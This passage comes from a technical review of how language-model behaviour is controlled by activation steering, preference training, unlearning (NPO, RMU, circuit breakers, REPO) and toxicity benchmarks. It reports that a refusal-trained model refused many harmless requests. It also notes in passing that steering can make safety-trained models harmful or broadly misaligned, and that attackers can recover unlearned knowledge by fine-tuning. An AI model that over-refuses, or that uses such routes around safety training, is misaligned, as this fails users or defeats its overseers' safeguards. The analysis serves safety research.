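T is the total strength and N is the number of steps. If the direction never changed, this would be ordinary addition with strength T. In practice the direction did change, and early steps had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with later ones (1 means the same direction). Tokens also moved in different directions, with an average similarity of only 0.29 between their total movements, whereas a fixed vector moves all tokens identically.

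Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench, which scores steered text from 0 to 2 for expressing a concept, following instructions and remaining fluent. On Gemma 2 2B, FLAS scored 1.015 with three steps and 0.837 with one. This is fairly good evidence that moving activations once in a straight line is too crude for many concepts. However, AxBench doesn't focus on harmful behavior. FLAS also gives up much of the simplicity of steering, because its network has 98 million parameters and needs training for each base model. Guan and colleagues compare flow-based, difference-in-means and probe-based steering with preference training.

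### Why small pushes should be cheap

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives how much steering should improve alignment and reduce helpfulness as the vector gets larger. It scores behavior from −1 to 1, as the probability of an aligned response minus that of a misaligned one, and measures helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question.

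They make three assumptions about how the steering vector changes the last hidden state. First, doubling the vector doubles the change. Second, on questions that involve the behavior, the change favors every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least some margin. Third, on unrelated questions, the change raises and lowers the logits of the likely answers at random, without favoring right or wrong ones.

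The margin means that each unit of steering multiplies the odds of an aligned response by at least a fixed factor. For the behavior score, this gives

score ≥ tanh(g × size + arctanh(starting score))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, arctanh is its inverse, and g reflects how well the vector separates aligned from misaligned answers. Near the middle of the S, the score rises roughly linearly with the vector's size.

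Helpfulness falls differently because of how softmax treats random noise. Suppose two wrong answers have logits of 0. Together they contribute e⁰ + e⁰ = 2 to the sum that softmax divides by. If noise raises one logit by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, their contribution grows to 2.26, at the expense of the right answer. Doubling the noise makes it 3.09, so the increase is about four times as large. Wolf and colleagues' bound is

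P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × k × (1 + (c × size)² / 2)]

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer before steering, c measures the noise per unit of steering, and k is a number between 0 and 1, with smaller values making the bound looser. The table uses g = 0.5 and c = 0.4, which are within the ranges that fit the paper's experiments, and sets k to 1 for simplicity. Before steering, the model has a behavior score of −0.5 and answers 80% of unrelated questions correctly.

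| Size of vector | Behavior score, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80% |
| 1 | −0.05 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 40% |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 2 increases the behavior score by 0.92 and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. Raising it from 4 to 8 increases the score by only 0.10 and lowers accuracy by another 24 points.

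The linear gain depends on the model's starting score. If an adversarial prompt has pushed the score down to −0.99, a vector of size 2 is guaranteed to raise it only to −0.93, and a vector of size 5 only to −0.15. A strength that works on ordinary prompts may therefore do very little against adversarial ones.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained version toward harmless and non-racist responses, and the safety-trained chat version toward harmful and racist ones. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the behavior score in every case. They also gave the steered models MMLU questions on subjects such as international law and medical genetics. The probability of the right answer peaked near zero steering and fell along a roughly parabolic curve, with only a moderate loss at 2.5. Programming performance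 followed the same pattern.

This supports the shape of the curves more than the exact constants, because Wolf and colleagues fitted g and c to the data. When they estimated g separately from hidden states, they got 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 3 from the fit. They attribute the difference to estimating g over the whole range of steering strengths, although most of the change in behavior happens in a narrower range.

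The argument that small pushes barely reduce helpfulness also has a gap, because the bound is an upper limit on helpfulness and can't rule out a much faster fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues partly fill this gap. They prove that in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, the increase in average prediction loss is proportional to the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. Such a model is already at the minimum of its loss, so a tiny step in any direction barely raises it. They also found that loss plotted against strength has the same U-shape near zero in eleven real language models.

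### Choosing a strength

Wolf and colleagues also conclude that, if their assumptions hold, a large enough vector can produce an aligned response to any adversarial prompt. But they observed the last hidden state changing in proportion to steering strength only at small strengths, and this can't continue indefinitely because models rescale that state before computing logits. If steering turned (2.5, 0.7) into (−197.5, 0.7), rescaling it to length 1 would give about (−1, 0.004), and almost any other prompt would give nearly the same vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output of a heavily steered model no longer depends on the prompt. In their experiments, the loss levels off at this point because the text can't get much worse.

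As steering strength increases, most words related to the target concept become more likely, peak, and then become less likely as a few tokens take over. For example, in *Genesis Steering* (2026), one vector's success rate rose from 3% at a strength of 2 to 83% at 10, then fell to 63% at 12, when 99% of outputs were degenerate. At a strength of 8, this vector succeeded 81% of the time with 34% degenerate outputs, while another succeeded 85% of the time with only 2%. Changing the vector may therefore help more than adjusting the strength.

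Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest steering strength that doesn't make the output degenerate, then choosing the strength below it that produces the most of the desired behavior within a set limit on lost quality. For safety, it makes sense to measure the behavior on adversarial prompts too, since their scores before steering may be much lower. The best strength also varies from prompt to prompt, which is another reason to use a gate like the one in DSAS.

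### When one direction carries several behaviors

Wolf and colleagues' theory assumes that the noise from steering does not systematically favor right or wrong answers. This assumption fails if the steering direction also carries something else the model needs, a problem known as entanglement. Suppose a steering vector for toxicity consistently lowered the logits of correct answers about sexual health. Accuracy on that subject would fall roughly in proportion to the vector's size, even for small vectors. An average over all MMLU subjects could hide the loss.

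Sometimes steering changes a second behavior because of the texts used to compute the vector. If the toxic examples were also more informal, their mean might be (3, 2) instead of (3, 1), with the second coordinate tracking informality. The steering vector would then be (2, 1), and subtracting 0.75 of it from (2.5, 0.7) would give (1.0, −0.05), which is less informal as well as less toxic. Better-matched examples would solve this, unless the model itself represents the two behaviors along overlapping directions.

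*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures this side effect as the average squared change along the directions of other features. For example, moving an activation by (−1.5, 0) changes its value on a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6 × −1.5 = −0.9, but doesn't affect a feature with the direction (0, 1). Moving it by (−1.5, 1.125) instead would leave the first feature unchanged but change the second by 1.125. The paper's method, COAST, looks for the least damaging compromise, giving more weight to directions that are prominent in ordinary text and keeping the activation's length fixed.

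On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Part of the correlation may arise because stronger steering both increases the damage and lowers accuracy. But COAST preserved up to 20% more accuracy than plain addition at the same steering success, so the direction of the steering seems to matter as well as its strength.

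Entanglement can also affect safety. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives examples in which steering made Qwen3.5-27B misbehave broadly, including on prompts that a version fine-tuned on insecure code refused.

A possible remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, most of which ideally have a single meaning. Eshraghi and colleagues build their vectors from a few such features and expect less entanglement than with a difference in means. Their experiments don't test this, because they used the same vector for every steering rule within each task. In the AxBench scores that Jin and colleagues compile for Gemma 2 9B, steering with sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.19 and difference-in-means steering scored 0.32. Those scores combine success with fluency and instruction-following, so they don't isolate entanglement,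 but they provide no evidence that the features make better steering vectors overall.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have an advantage over steering. They show that a single step of preference training has an effect similar to adding a small steering vector. But training takes many such steps on examples of several behaviors, so changing one behavior need not disturb the others at random, as adding one large steering vector does.

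## Training-time control: what each objective changes in the weights

Training-time control changes the model's weights, so unlike a decoding rule or a steering vector, it needs no extra code when the model runs. The developer chooses a loss, a number computed from example texts, and an optimizer changes the weights in small steps that lower it. The optimizer can make any change that lowers the loss, including ones the developer didn't intend, so what the loss leaves out affects the trained model as much as what it measures.

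### Further training on clean text

The simplest method continues ordinary training on text without the unwanted content. The loss is

loss = − average of log P(token | earlier tokens), over clean text

Fine-tuning on clean text makes toxic language rarer only indirectly. Raising the probability of "friend" after "My neighbor is a" lowers the probability of "moron", because probabilities must sum to 1. But clean text contains few openings like "You are such a piece of", so the training loss hardly depends on how the model continues them.

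Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried this on GPT-2 small as a baseline. On 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity fell only from 0.51 to 0.45, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28 to 46. The clean texts were GPT-2's own most probable continuations, which tend to be repetitive, so human writing might have cost less fluency. (Filtering the pretraining data, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), uses the same loss but leaves the unwanted text out from the start.)

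The same loss becomes refusal training when the examples are harmful requests paired with written refusals. Training raises the probability of the refusals after those requests, but the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to any others. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 4,000 such pairs alone. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, fell from 18.3% to 0.05%, but the MMLU score fell from 54% to 9%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering rather than forgotten the subjects, which fits their finding that it refused many harmless instructions. Mixing in 12,000 ordinary instructions restored the MMLU score, but attacks then succeeded 15.3% of the time.

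LoRA (low-rank adaptation) gave a better result with the refusal pairs alone. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, which limits what training can change. Attack success fell to 0.45% and the MMLU score stayed at 53%. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the correction lying mostly at right angles to the directions that the original weights use. Both runs used the same loss function, so the loss function alone doesn't determine what training changes.

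### Preference training and guided decoding

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses and a reward model learns to score responses from their choices. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of log(trained probability / base probability). It is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as the trained model moves away from the base model, so β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring response.

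With the penalty, the best model for a given prompt has a simple formula:

P*(response) = P_base(response) × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the best model, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

reward = β × (log P* − log P_base + log Z)

Putting this into the objective cancels P_base and leaves

objective = β × log Z − β × KL(trained model, P*)

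Z doesn't depend on the trained model, so the objective is highest when the remaining KL divergence is 0, which happens only when the trained model equals P*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, and *EXACT* (2026), which describes a decoding-time method, derives the same formula.

The formula for P* is also the rule for reward-guided decoding, with 1/β as the guidance strength, so a heavier penalty in training corresponds to weaker guidance in decoding. If the reward is log P(attribute | response) and β is 1, P* is the distribution that GeDi and FUDGE approximate one token at a time. Korbak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and guided decoding are two ways of approximating the same target. Either can fail because the target is wrong, for example when the discriminator classifies dialect as abuse, or because the approximation is poor. Guided decoding must estimate during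 generation how each unfinished text will end. Training fits its approximation in advance on the training prompts, and the result may not carry over to unusual ones.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The harmful one has a base probability of 0.8, the harmless one has 0.2, and the harmless one's reward is higher by 4. With β = 1, the new probability of the harmful answer is

0.8 × e^(−4) / (0.8 × e^(−4) + 0.2) = 0.0147 / 0.2147 ≈ 0.07

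A larger reward gap or a lighter penalty reduces this probability further, but never to zero:

| Reward gap ÷ β | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 8 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.00005% |

### What a small remaining probability means

No finite reward can bring a probability to zero, because e raised to a finite number is always positive. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls methods with this property support-preserving, because every response that was possible before is still possible afterward. The paper contrasts them with an ideal eliminator, which sets the probability of every harmful response to 0 and keeps the other probabilities in proportion. The penalty also keeps training from giving any probability to a response that had none in the base model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

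A nonzero probability of harmful output does not show that a preference-trained model has kept its harmful capabilities. Softmax gives every token some probability, so every language model can in principle write every text. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular 200-token recipe with a probability of about 1 in 10^940, even though it contained no information about the recipe. Conversely, a perfect output filter would make the recipe impossible to obtain through the interface while the weights still contained every step.

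The formula also describes only the probabilities of responses, and very different weights can produce the same probabilities. One model may have lost its chemistry knowledge, while another may still have it but have learned to refuse the training prompts. They could behave identically on those prompts but differ on a reworded one or after further training. Only a recovery test or an examination of the model's internals could tell them apart.

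### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a separate reward model and must keep generating responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that targets the same P* without either requirement. DPO assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If A's reward is 4 higher than B's, this probability is 98.2%.

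The formula for P* expresses each reward as β × log(P* / P_base) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the difference, leaving a loss that needs only the probabilities from the two models:

gap = β × [log(P_new / P_base for the preferred answer) − log(P_new / P_base for the rejected answer)]

DPO loss = −log σ(gap)

In the two-answer example, the gap starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69. Training raises the probability of the harmless answer from 0.2 to 0.93 and lowers that of the harmful one from 0.8 to 0.07, which brings the gap to 4 and the loss to 0.02. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one by an amount proportional to σ(−gap). This factor falls from 0.5 to 0.02 in the example, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that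 the model could degenerate without this factor.

If raters choose the harmless answer 98.2% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 4, but if they always choose it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) notes that the reward is undefined in this second case, and that DPO then ignores the penalty and overfits. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the argument from finite rewards may not apply to DPO. Even so, the probability of the harmful answer won't reach exactly zero in a finite number of steps.

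The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers in a training pair, so it doesn't control the probabilities of other answers. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 0.3, a harmful answer in the training data has 0.3, and a differently worded harmful answer has 0.4. If training changes these to 0.15, 0.005 and 0.845, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.03 at β = 1, but the refusal becomes half as likely and the total probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.7 to 0.85.

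*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts instead reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The main cause was training pairs whose preferred and rejected responses produced similar hidden states, and removing those pairs largely prevented the problem.

DPO can also reduce toxic language, given suitable preference pairs. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuations normally and the toxic ones under PPLM's guidance, so a decoding-time method helped produce the training data. Training made the model less toxic while barely changing its individual weights.

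### Negative preference optimization

A developer who wants a model to forget certain documents may have no preferred answer to train it on instead. The obvious approach is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to lower log P(unwanted text). But log P has no lower limit, and the updates don't weaken once the model stops producing the text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent soon ruined the whole model, which began to write gibberish.

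Their method, NPO, removes the preferred answer from the DPO loss:

NPO loss = (2 / β) × log(1 + ratio^β), where ratio = P_new(unwanted text) / P_base(unwanted text)

The NPO loss can't fall below 0. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2 × ratio^β / (1 + ratio^β), where ratio is the text's current probability divided by its probability before training. This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.02 once the text is 100 times less likely. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 at that point, and as β approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

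NPO doesn't specify what the model should write instead, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out. Developers don't have to write replacements, but the probability NPO takes from the original text can shift to a wrong answer, nonsense or the same fact in other words. Developers therefore usually add a retain loss, the ordinary training loss on text the model should still handle well.

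Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, made it unlearn some of them, and compared it with a model that had never seen those authors. This comparison comes close to the strict standard of unlearning and is practical because the dataset is small. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, only NPO with a retain loss produced a model that passed a statistical test of similarity to the comparison model and kept most of its general ability. That model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but wrongly.

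Giving the retain loss more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. Hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from ordinary science in this way.

### Representation misdirection

NPO works on output probabilities, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on hidden states, a contrast that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also draws. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of RMU called CUT. They computed a steering vector by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism". They then trained the weights until the model's activations on biology papers had shifted along this vector, rather than adding it at run time.

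RMU replaces the novice vector with a random one, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains. Its loss has one term for texts to forget and one for texts to retain:

RMU loss = average |h_new − c × u|² on forget texts + α × average |h_new − h_base|² on retain texts

Here u is a random vector of length 1, c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the retain term. If u were (0.6, 0.8) and c were 5, the loss would pull the activation of every token in every forget text toward (3, 4), whatever its original value.

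If every token has the same activation, later layers receive no information about the text's content. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) derives that the next-token logits then become random, which leads to nonsense or wrong answers. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used RMU against toxicity in GPT-2 small, perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18 to about 2,080.

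*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a milder objective, PINT, which only requires that the final activations carry no information about the next token. The activations can still differ in other ways, for example between an actor and a literature professor. The paper proves that the PINT loss is small whenever the RMU loss is small, so RMU erases more than is necessary to remove information about the next token.

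With CUT, Li and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the biology part of WMDP from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply. The retain texts came from Wikipedia and contained little about either subject, so the retain term did little to preserve the model's knowledge of them.

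The choice of target can also have side effects. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), replacing the random vector with one for truthfulness made models score higher on a truthfulness test while they unlearned hazardous knowledge.

The RMU loss can fall without the model forgetting what it was trained to forget. In one attempt in *Compared to What?* (2026), GPT-2 still answered every question it was supposed to forget. GPT-2's activation vector has a length of about 3,000 at the first token of a text, compared with about 87 at other tokens. Because the loss squares distances, the first token counted over a thousand times as much as any other, and almost the whole update went into moving its activation.

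Li and colleagues computed the RMU loss at a single layer and trained only that layer and the two before it. All the other layers keep their original weights, including the later ones that turn activations into answers. If an attacker can restore the activations that reach those later layers, the layers may work as before. This could help explain why Che and colleagues recovered much of the targeted knowledge with a little fine-tuning.

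### Representation rerouting

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, applies a similar idea to harmful compliance. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use the loss

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of h_new and h_base) on harmful responses

and add a retain term like RMU's. For a base activation of (2.5, 0.7), the loss is 0 at (−0.7, 2.5), which is at right angles to it. It is also 0 at (−70, 250) and at (−2.5, −0.7), because the loss ignores length and accepts any angle of 90 degrees or more. This avoids having to tune a target length, and it trained stably where the RMU loss failed to converge. But the activation can end up almost anywhere, and Zou and colleagues found that its length often grew dramatically.

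Training begins with all the loss weight on rerouting and ends with it split equally between rerouting and retention. The retain texts include ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look harmful and, for Llama-3, refusals. Without the refusals, the model resisted attacks better but lost general ability.

A safety-trained model rarely enters the state in which it writes harmful responses. To produce that state, Zou and colleagues fed the model harmful responses with the requests removed. The loss therefore acts on the activations that occur when the model writes, for example, bomb instructions, not on the prompt. They argue that this makes the defense independent of the attack, since the model must pass through those activations however the attacker phrases the request.

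The argument depends on harmful responses always producing activations close to those in the training examples. The paper's own experiments suggest a limit to this assumption. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted attacks best in that category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over to other categories less well than training on a broad one.

### Representation erasure

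Rerouting moves harmful activations away from where they were, and RMU moves them to an arbitrary point. Representation erasure (REPO), by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, makes harmful activations match those of harmless text. Like DPO, it trains on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless, for each prompt.

A small discriminator reads the activation of each token in the last layer and estimates the probability that it comes from a toxic continuation. Training lowers the discriminator's error by changing the discriminator, while it changes the language model to lower

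a × KL(base model, new model) on harmless text − (1 − a) × discriminator error

where a is between 0 and 1. The minus sign means that the language model improves on this loss when the discriminator does worse. The KL term keeps its predictions on harmless text close to the original ones. Without it, the model could make all activations identical and lose the ability to write.

A gradient reversal layer lets both kinds of training happen in one step. Suppose toxic tokens have an average activation of (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The discriminator learns that a high first coordinate indicates toxicity. The ordinary gradient would lower the discriminator's error further by changing the language model so that toxic tokens had an even higher first coordinate. The reversal layer multiplies that gradient by −1 before it reaches the language model, so the coordinate falls instead. Further training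 fits the discriminator to whatever difference remains, then removes that difference from the language model's activations too. If the process succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than 50% on every token.

The logits are computed directly from the last layer's activations. If those activations are the same after toxic and harmless text, so are the next-token probabilities, and the model has no tendency to continue toxic text with more toxic text. On GPT-2 small, REPO reduced average toxicity from 0.51 to 0.19, while perplexity barely changed, from 28.0 to 28.2. Judging each token separately was important because, when the discriminator received averages over several tokens, the changes spread to nearby harmless words and the trade-off between toxicity and fluency got worse.

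REPO can remove only the differences that its discriminator detects. With a one-layer discriminator instead of a two-layer one, toxicity fell only to 0.24, so the simpler discriminator had missed differences that still affected the output. A larger one might find more. The loss also allows earlier layers to keep information about toxicity, as long as it no longer reaches the last layer. The toxic examples all came from PPLM, so REPO had no direct training on kinds of abuse that PPLM doesn't produce. REPO resisted relearning better than DPO, NPO, RMU and rerouting in Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' own tests, but these covered toxic language in small models, not hazardous knowledge.

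## Automatic toxicity tests: toxicity against fluency

Researchers have mostly compared detoxification methods by measuring the toxicity and perplexity of text that a model generates from thousands of prompts. The test takes little effort to run, and researchers have applied it to decoding-time guidance, activation steering and training, though rarely in the same experiment. Results are hard to compare across papers because perplexity depends heavily on how the tokens were sampled, and the classifier used to score toxicity has changed over the years.

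### The DExperts comparison of 2021

The usual reference point is Liu and colleagues' evaluation of DExperts. They ran the standard RealToxicityPrompts test on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts and used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to compute perplexity.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no control | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 |
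| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.6 |
| Clean-text training | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 |

DExperts produced less toxic text than GeDi, with about half the perplexity. The only purely training-time baseline was clean-text training, which simply trained the model further on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about 150,000 documents. It reduced fluency about as much as DExperts did, but its toxicity probability was almost three times as high. PPLM, the baseline closest to activation steering, was so slow that Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 prompts.

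The expert had little effect on its own, so most of the benefit came from contrasting it with the anti-expert. Neither model had to be large. With GPT-2 Small in both roles, toxicity probability was 0.118, although perplexity rose to 38.2. Three minutes of training on just 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. The method also lowered GPT-3 Ada's toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, even though OpenAI's interface provided only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

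If all 25 continuations of a prompt were equally likely to be toxic, a toxicity probability of 0.128 would mean that about 0.55% of continuations were toxic, compared with 2.9% for the base model.

### The 2026 replication

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on GPT-2 Small, using the original paper's expert and anti-expert of that size. They generated one continuation per prompt for a subset of RealToxicityPrompts, but don't report how many prompts it contained. Without control, 4.2% of continuations scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity, and with DExperts none did.

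Most of the apparent improvement over the 2021 result comes from the different way of counting. With one continuation per prompt, a toxic rate of 0.55% would already give a safety rate of about 99.5%. How much more a perfect score shows depends on the sample size, which is not reported. With 500 prompts, for example, a method with a true toxic rate of 0.6% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

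Surana and colleagues also lowered the guidance strength from 2 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. They list no such penalty for the uncontrolled model, so the penalty may account for part of the improvement. They made these changes because the guided text had become repetitive, a sign of lost fluency, but they didn't measure perplexity. The replication therefore supports the claim that DExperts reduces toxicity but can't confirm that it does so with little loss of fluency.

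They then tried ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that express hostility toward 13 minority groups without slurs. The safety rate was 98.5%. Surana and colleagues suggest that the anti-expert learned from openly abusive comments and too few examples of coded hostility, which is plausible. But they didn't run the uncontrolled model on ToxiGen, so it's unclear how much DExperts helped. Perspective also tends to miss politely worded hate, so the true rate of harmful continuations may be well above 1.5%.

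DExperts raised the average time per generation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of equal size instead of one should take roughly three times as long, so the implementation probably accounts for part of the tenfold increase. The average was 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen, where Surana and colleagues allowed 30 tokens instead of 20. The higher limit alone would raise the average to 3.0 seconds. They interpret the increase as extra effort on difficult prompts, but DExperts does the same computation for every token, whatever the text is about.

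Some decoding methods slow generation much less than others. Ko and colleagues timed SASA against RAD (reward-augmented decoding), which adds a reward model's score for each candidate token to that token's logit. On Llama-2-7B, a test run took 2.9 hours without control, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD.

### Activation addition and its borrowed baselines

Turner and colleagues compared activation addition, their steering method, with decoding-time guidance on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured average toxicity rather than the highest score among 25 continuations. On OPT-6.7B, an open-weight model from Meta, steering reduced average toxicity to 0.112, compared with 0.122 for PREADD-D, the best decoding method. Perplexity was 13.8 for steering and 56.6 for PREADD-D, so steering appeared to produce less toxic and more fluent text.

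PREADD needs no discriminator. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, run the base model twice at each step, once on the plain prompt and once with a prefix that encourages toxic text. They then set

new log-probability = plain log-probability − (log-probability with prefix − plain log-probability)

and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Before rescaling, a token that the prefix makes four times as likely becomes four times less likely. In PREADD-D, the prefix is a toxic sentence chosen for its similarity to the prompt. Simply instructing OPT to avoid toxic text backfired, raising average toxicity from 0.152 to 0.200. (OPT had no training in following instructions.)

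Turner and colleagues took the PREADD figures from that paper instead of running the method again, and the conditions didn't match. They sampled only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 30% of the probability and penalized tokens that had already appeared often. Pei and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary. The two teams also measured perplexity with different versions of GPT-3. As a result, OPT without any control has a perplexity of 8.9 in one paper and 49.9 in the other. Comparing each method with its own baseline gives a different picture:

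| Method | Average toxicity, before and after | Change | Perplexity, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 0.134 → 0.112 | −16% | 8.9 → 13.8 | +55% |
| PREADD-D | 0.152 → 0.122 | −20% | 49.9 → 56.6 | +13% |

On these figures, PREADD-D reduced toxicity slightly more and reduced fluency less. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, since the narrow sampling had probably removed some toxic text before steering began. Activation addition modestly reduced toxicity in OPT, but the experiment gives no good reason to prefer it to decoding-time guidance. On Llama-3-8B, activation addition had an even smaller effect, reducing toxicity from 0.114 to 0.108.

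The PREADD paper's results for FUDGE have the same problem. FUDGE's perplexity of 22.1 is less than half the base model's because it samples only from the 100 most likely tokens, unlike the other methods in the paper.

### Newer steering methods on Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Later steering studies ran their baselines themselves. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues tested nine steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the output with a classifier and with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a judge.

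Activation addition had almost no effect. On Gemma, it lowered the share of continuations that the classifier labeled toxic from 4.17% to 3.96%. A difference-in-means vector lowered the share to 1.20%, and PID steering lowered it to 0.51%. On Llama, the share was 5.80% without steering, 1.82% with the difference-in-means vector and 0.72% with PID steering.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues report that PID steering reduced toxicity roughly eightfold according to both the classifier and the judge, but their figures support this only for the classifier. The toxicity rate measured by the judge fell from 13.4% to 2.9% on Gemma (a factor of 4.6) and from 15.0% to 4.4% on Llama (a factor of 3.4). PID steering's lead over the next-best method was about the size of the variation between runs.

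PID steering moderately degraded both models. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.0 to 15.2 on Gemma and from 9.1 to 9.6 on Llama. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with Mistral-7B, rose by 5% on Gemma and 7% on Llama.

Results depend on the steering strength, so comparing methods at arbitrary strengths can mislead. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues reported each method at the strength that produced the least toxicity without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. Their test prompts came from TET, a set of provocative prompts drawn from real conversations with language models.

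| Method | Gemma 2 2B, toxic output | Qwen 2.5 7B, toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Difference in means | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference in means with DSAS | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS and gate trained together | 0.9% | 14.8% |

LinEAS, which learns its changes to all layers jointly, gave the best result on Gemma and one of the worst on Qwen when trained together with a gate like the one in DSAS. CAST did poorly on Gemma and well on Qwen. How methods rank on one model is therefore a poor guide to how they rank on another, although adding DSAS to the difference-in-means vector helped on both.

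This design is better than comparing single settings, but its budget is based on how well the model predicts Wikipedia text, which doesn't guarantee that the steered continuations are fluent. Choosing the strength on the test prompts also makes every result somewhat optimistic. Neither this study nor the PID study included decoding-time guidance or training-time control.

### SASA on newer models

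Ko and colleagues first tested SASA on GPT-2 Large with the 10,000 prompts from 2021. Their comparison combines new measurements with figures from earlier papers, so the perplexities again aren't comparable. The 32.4 for DExperts is the original figure, while the 6.6 for the base model is a new measurement. A reader might conclude that DExperts raised perplexity fivefold, but in the original experiment it rose by about a quarter.

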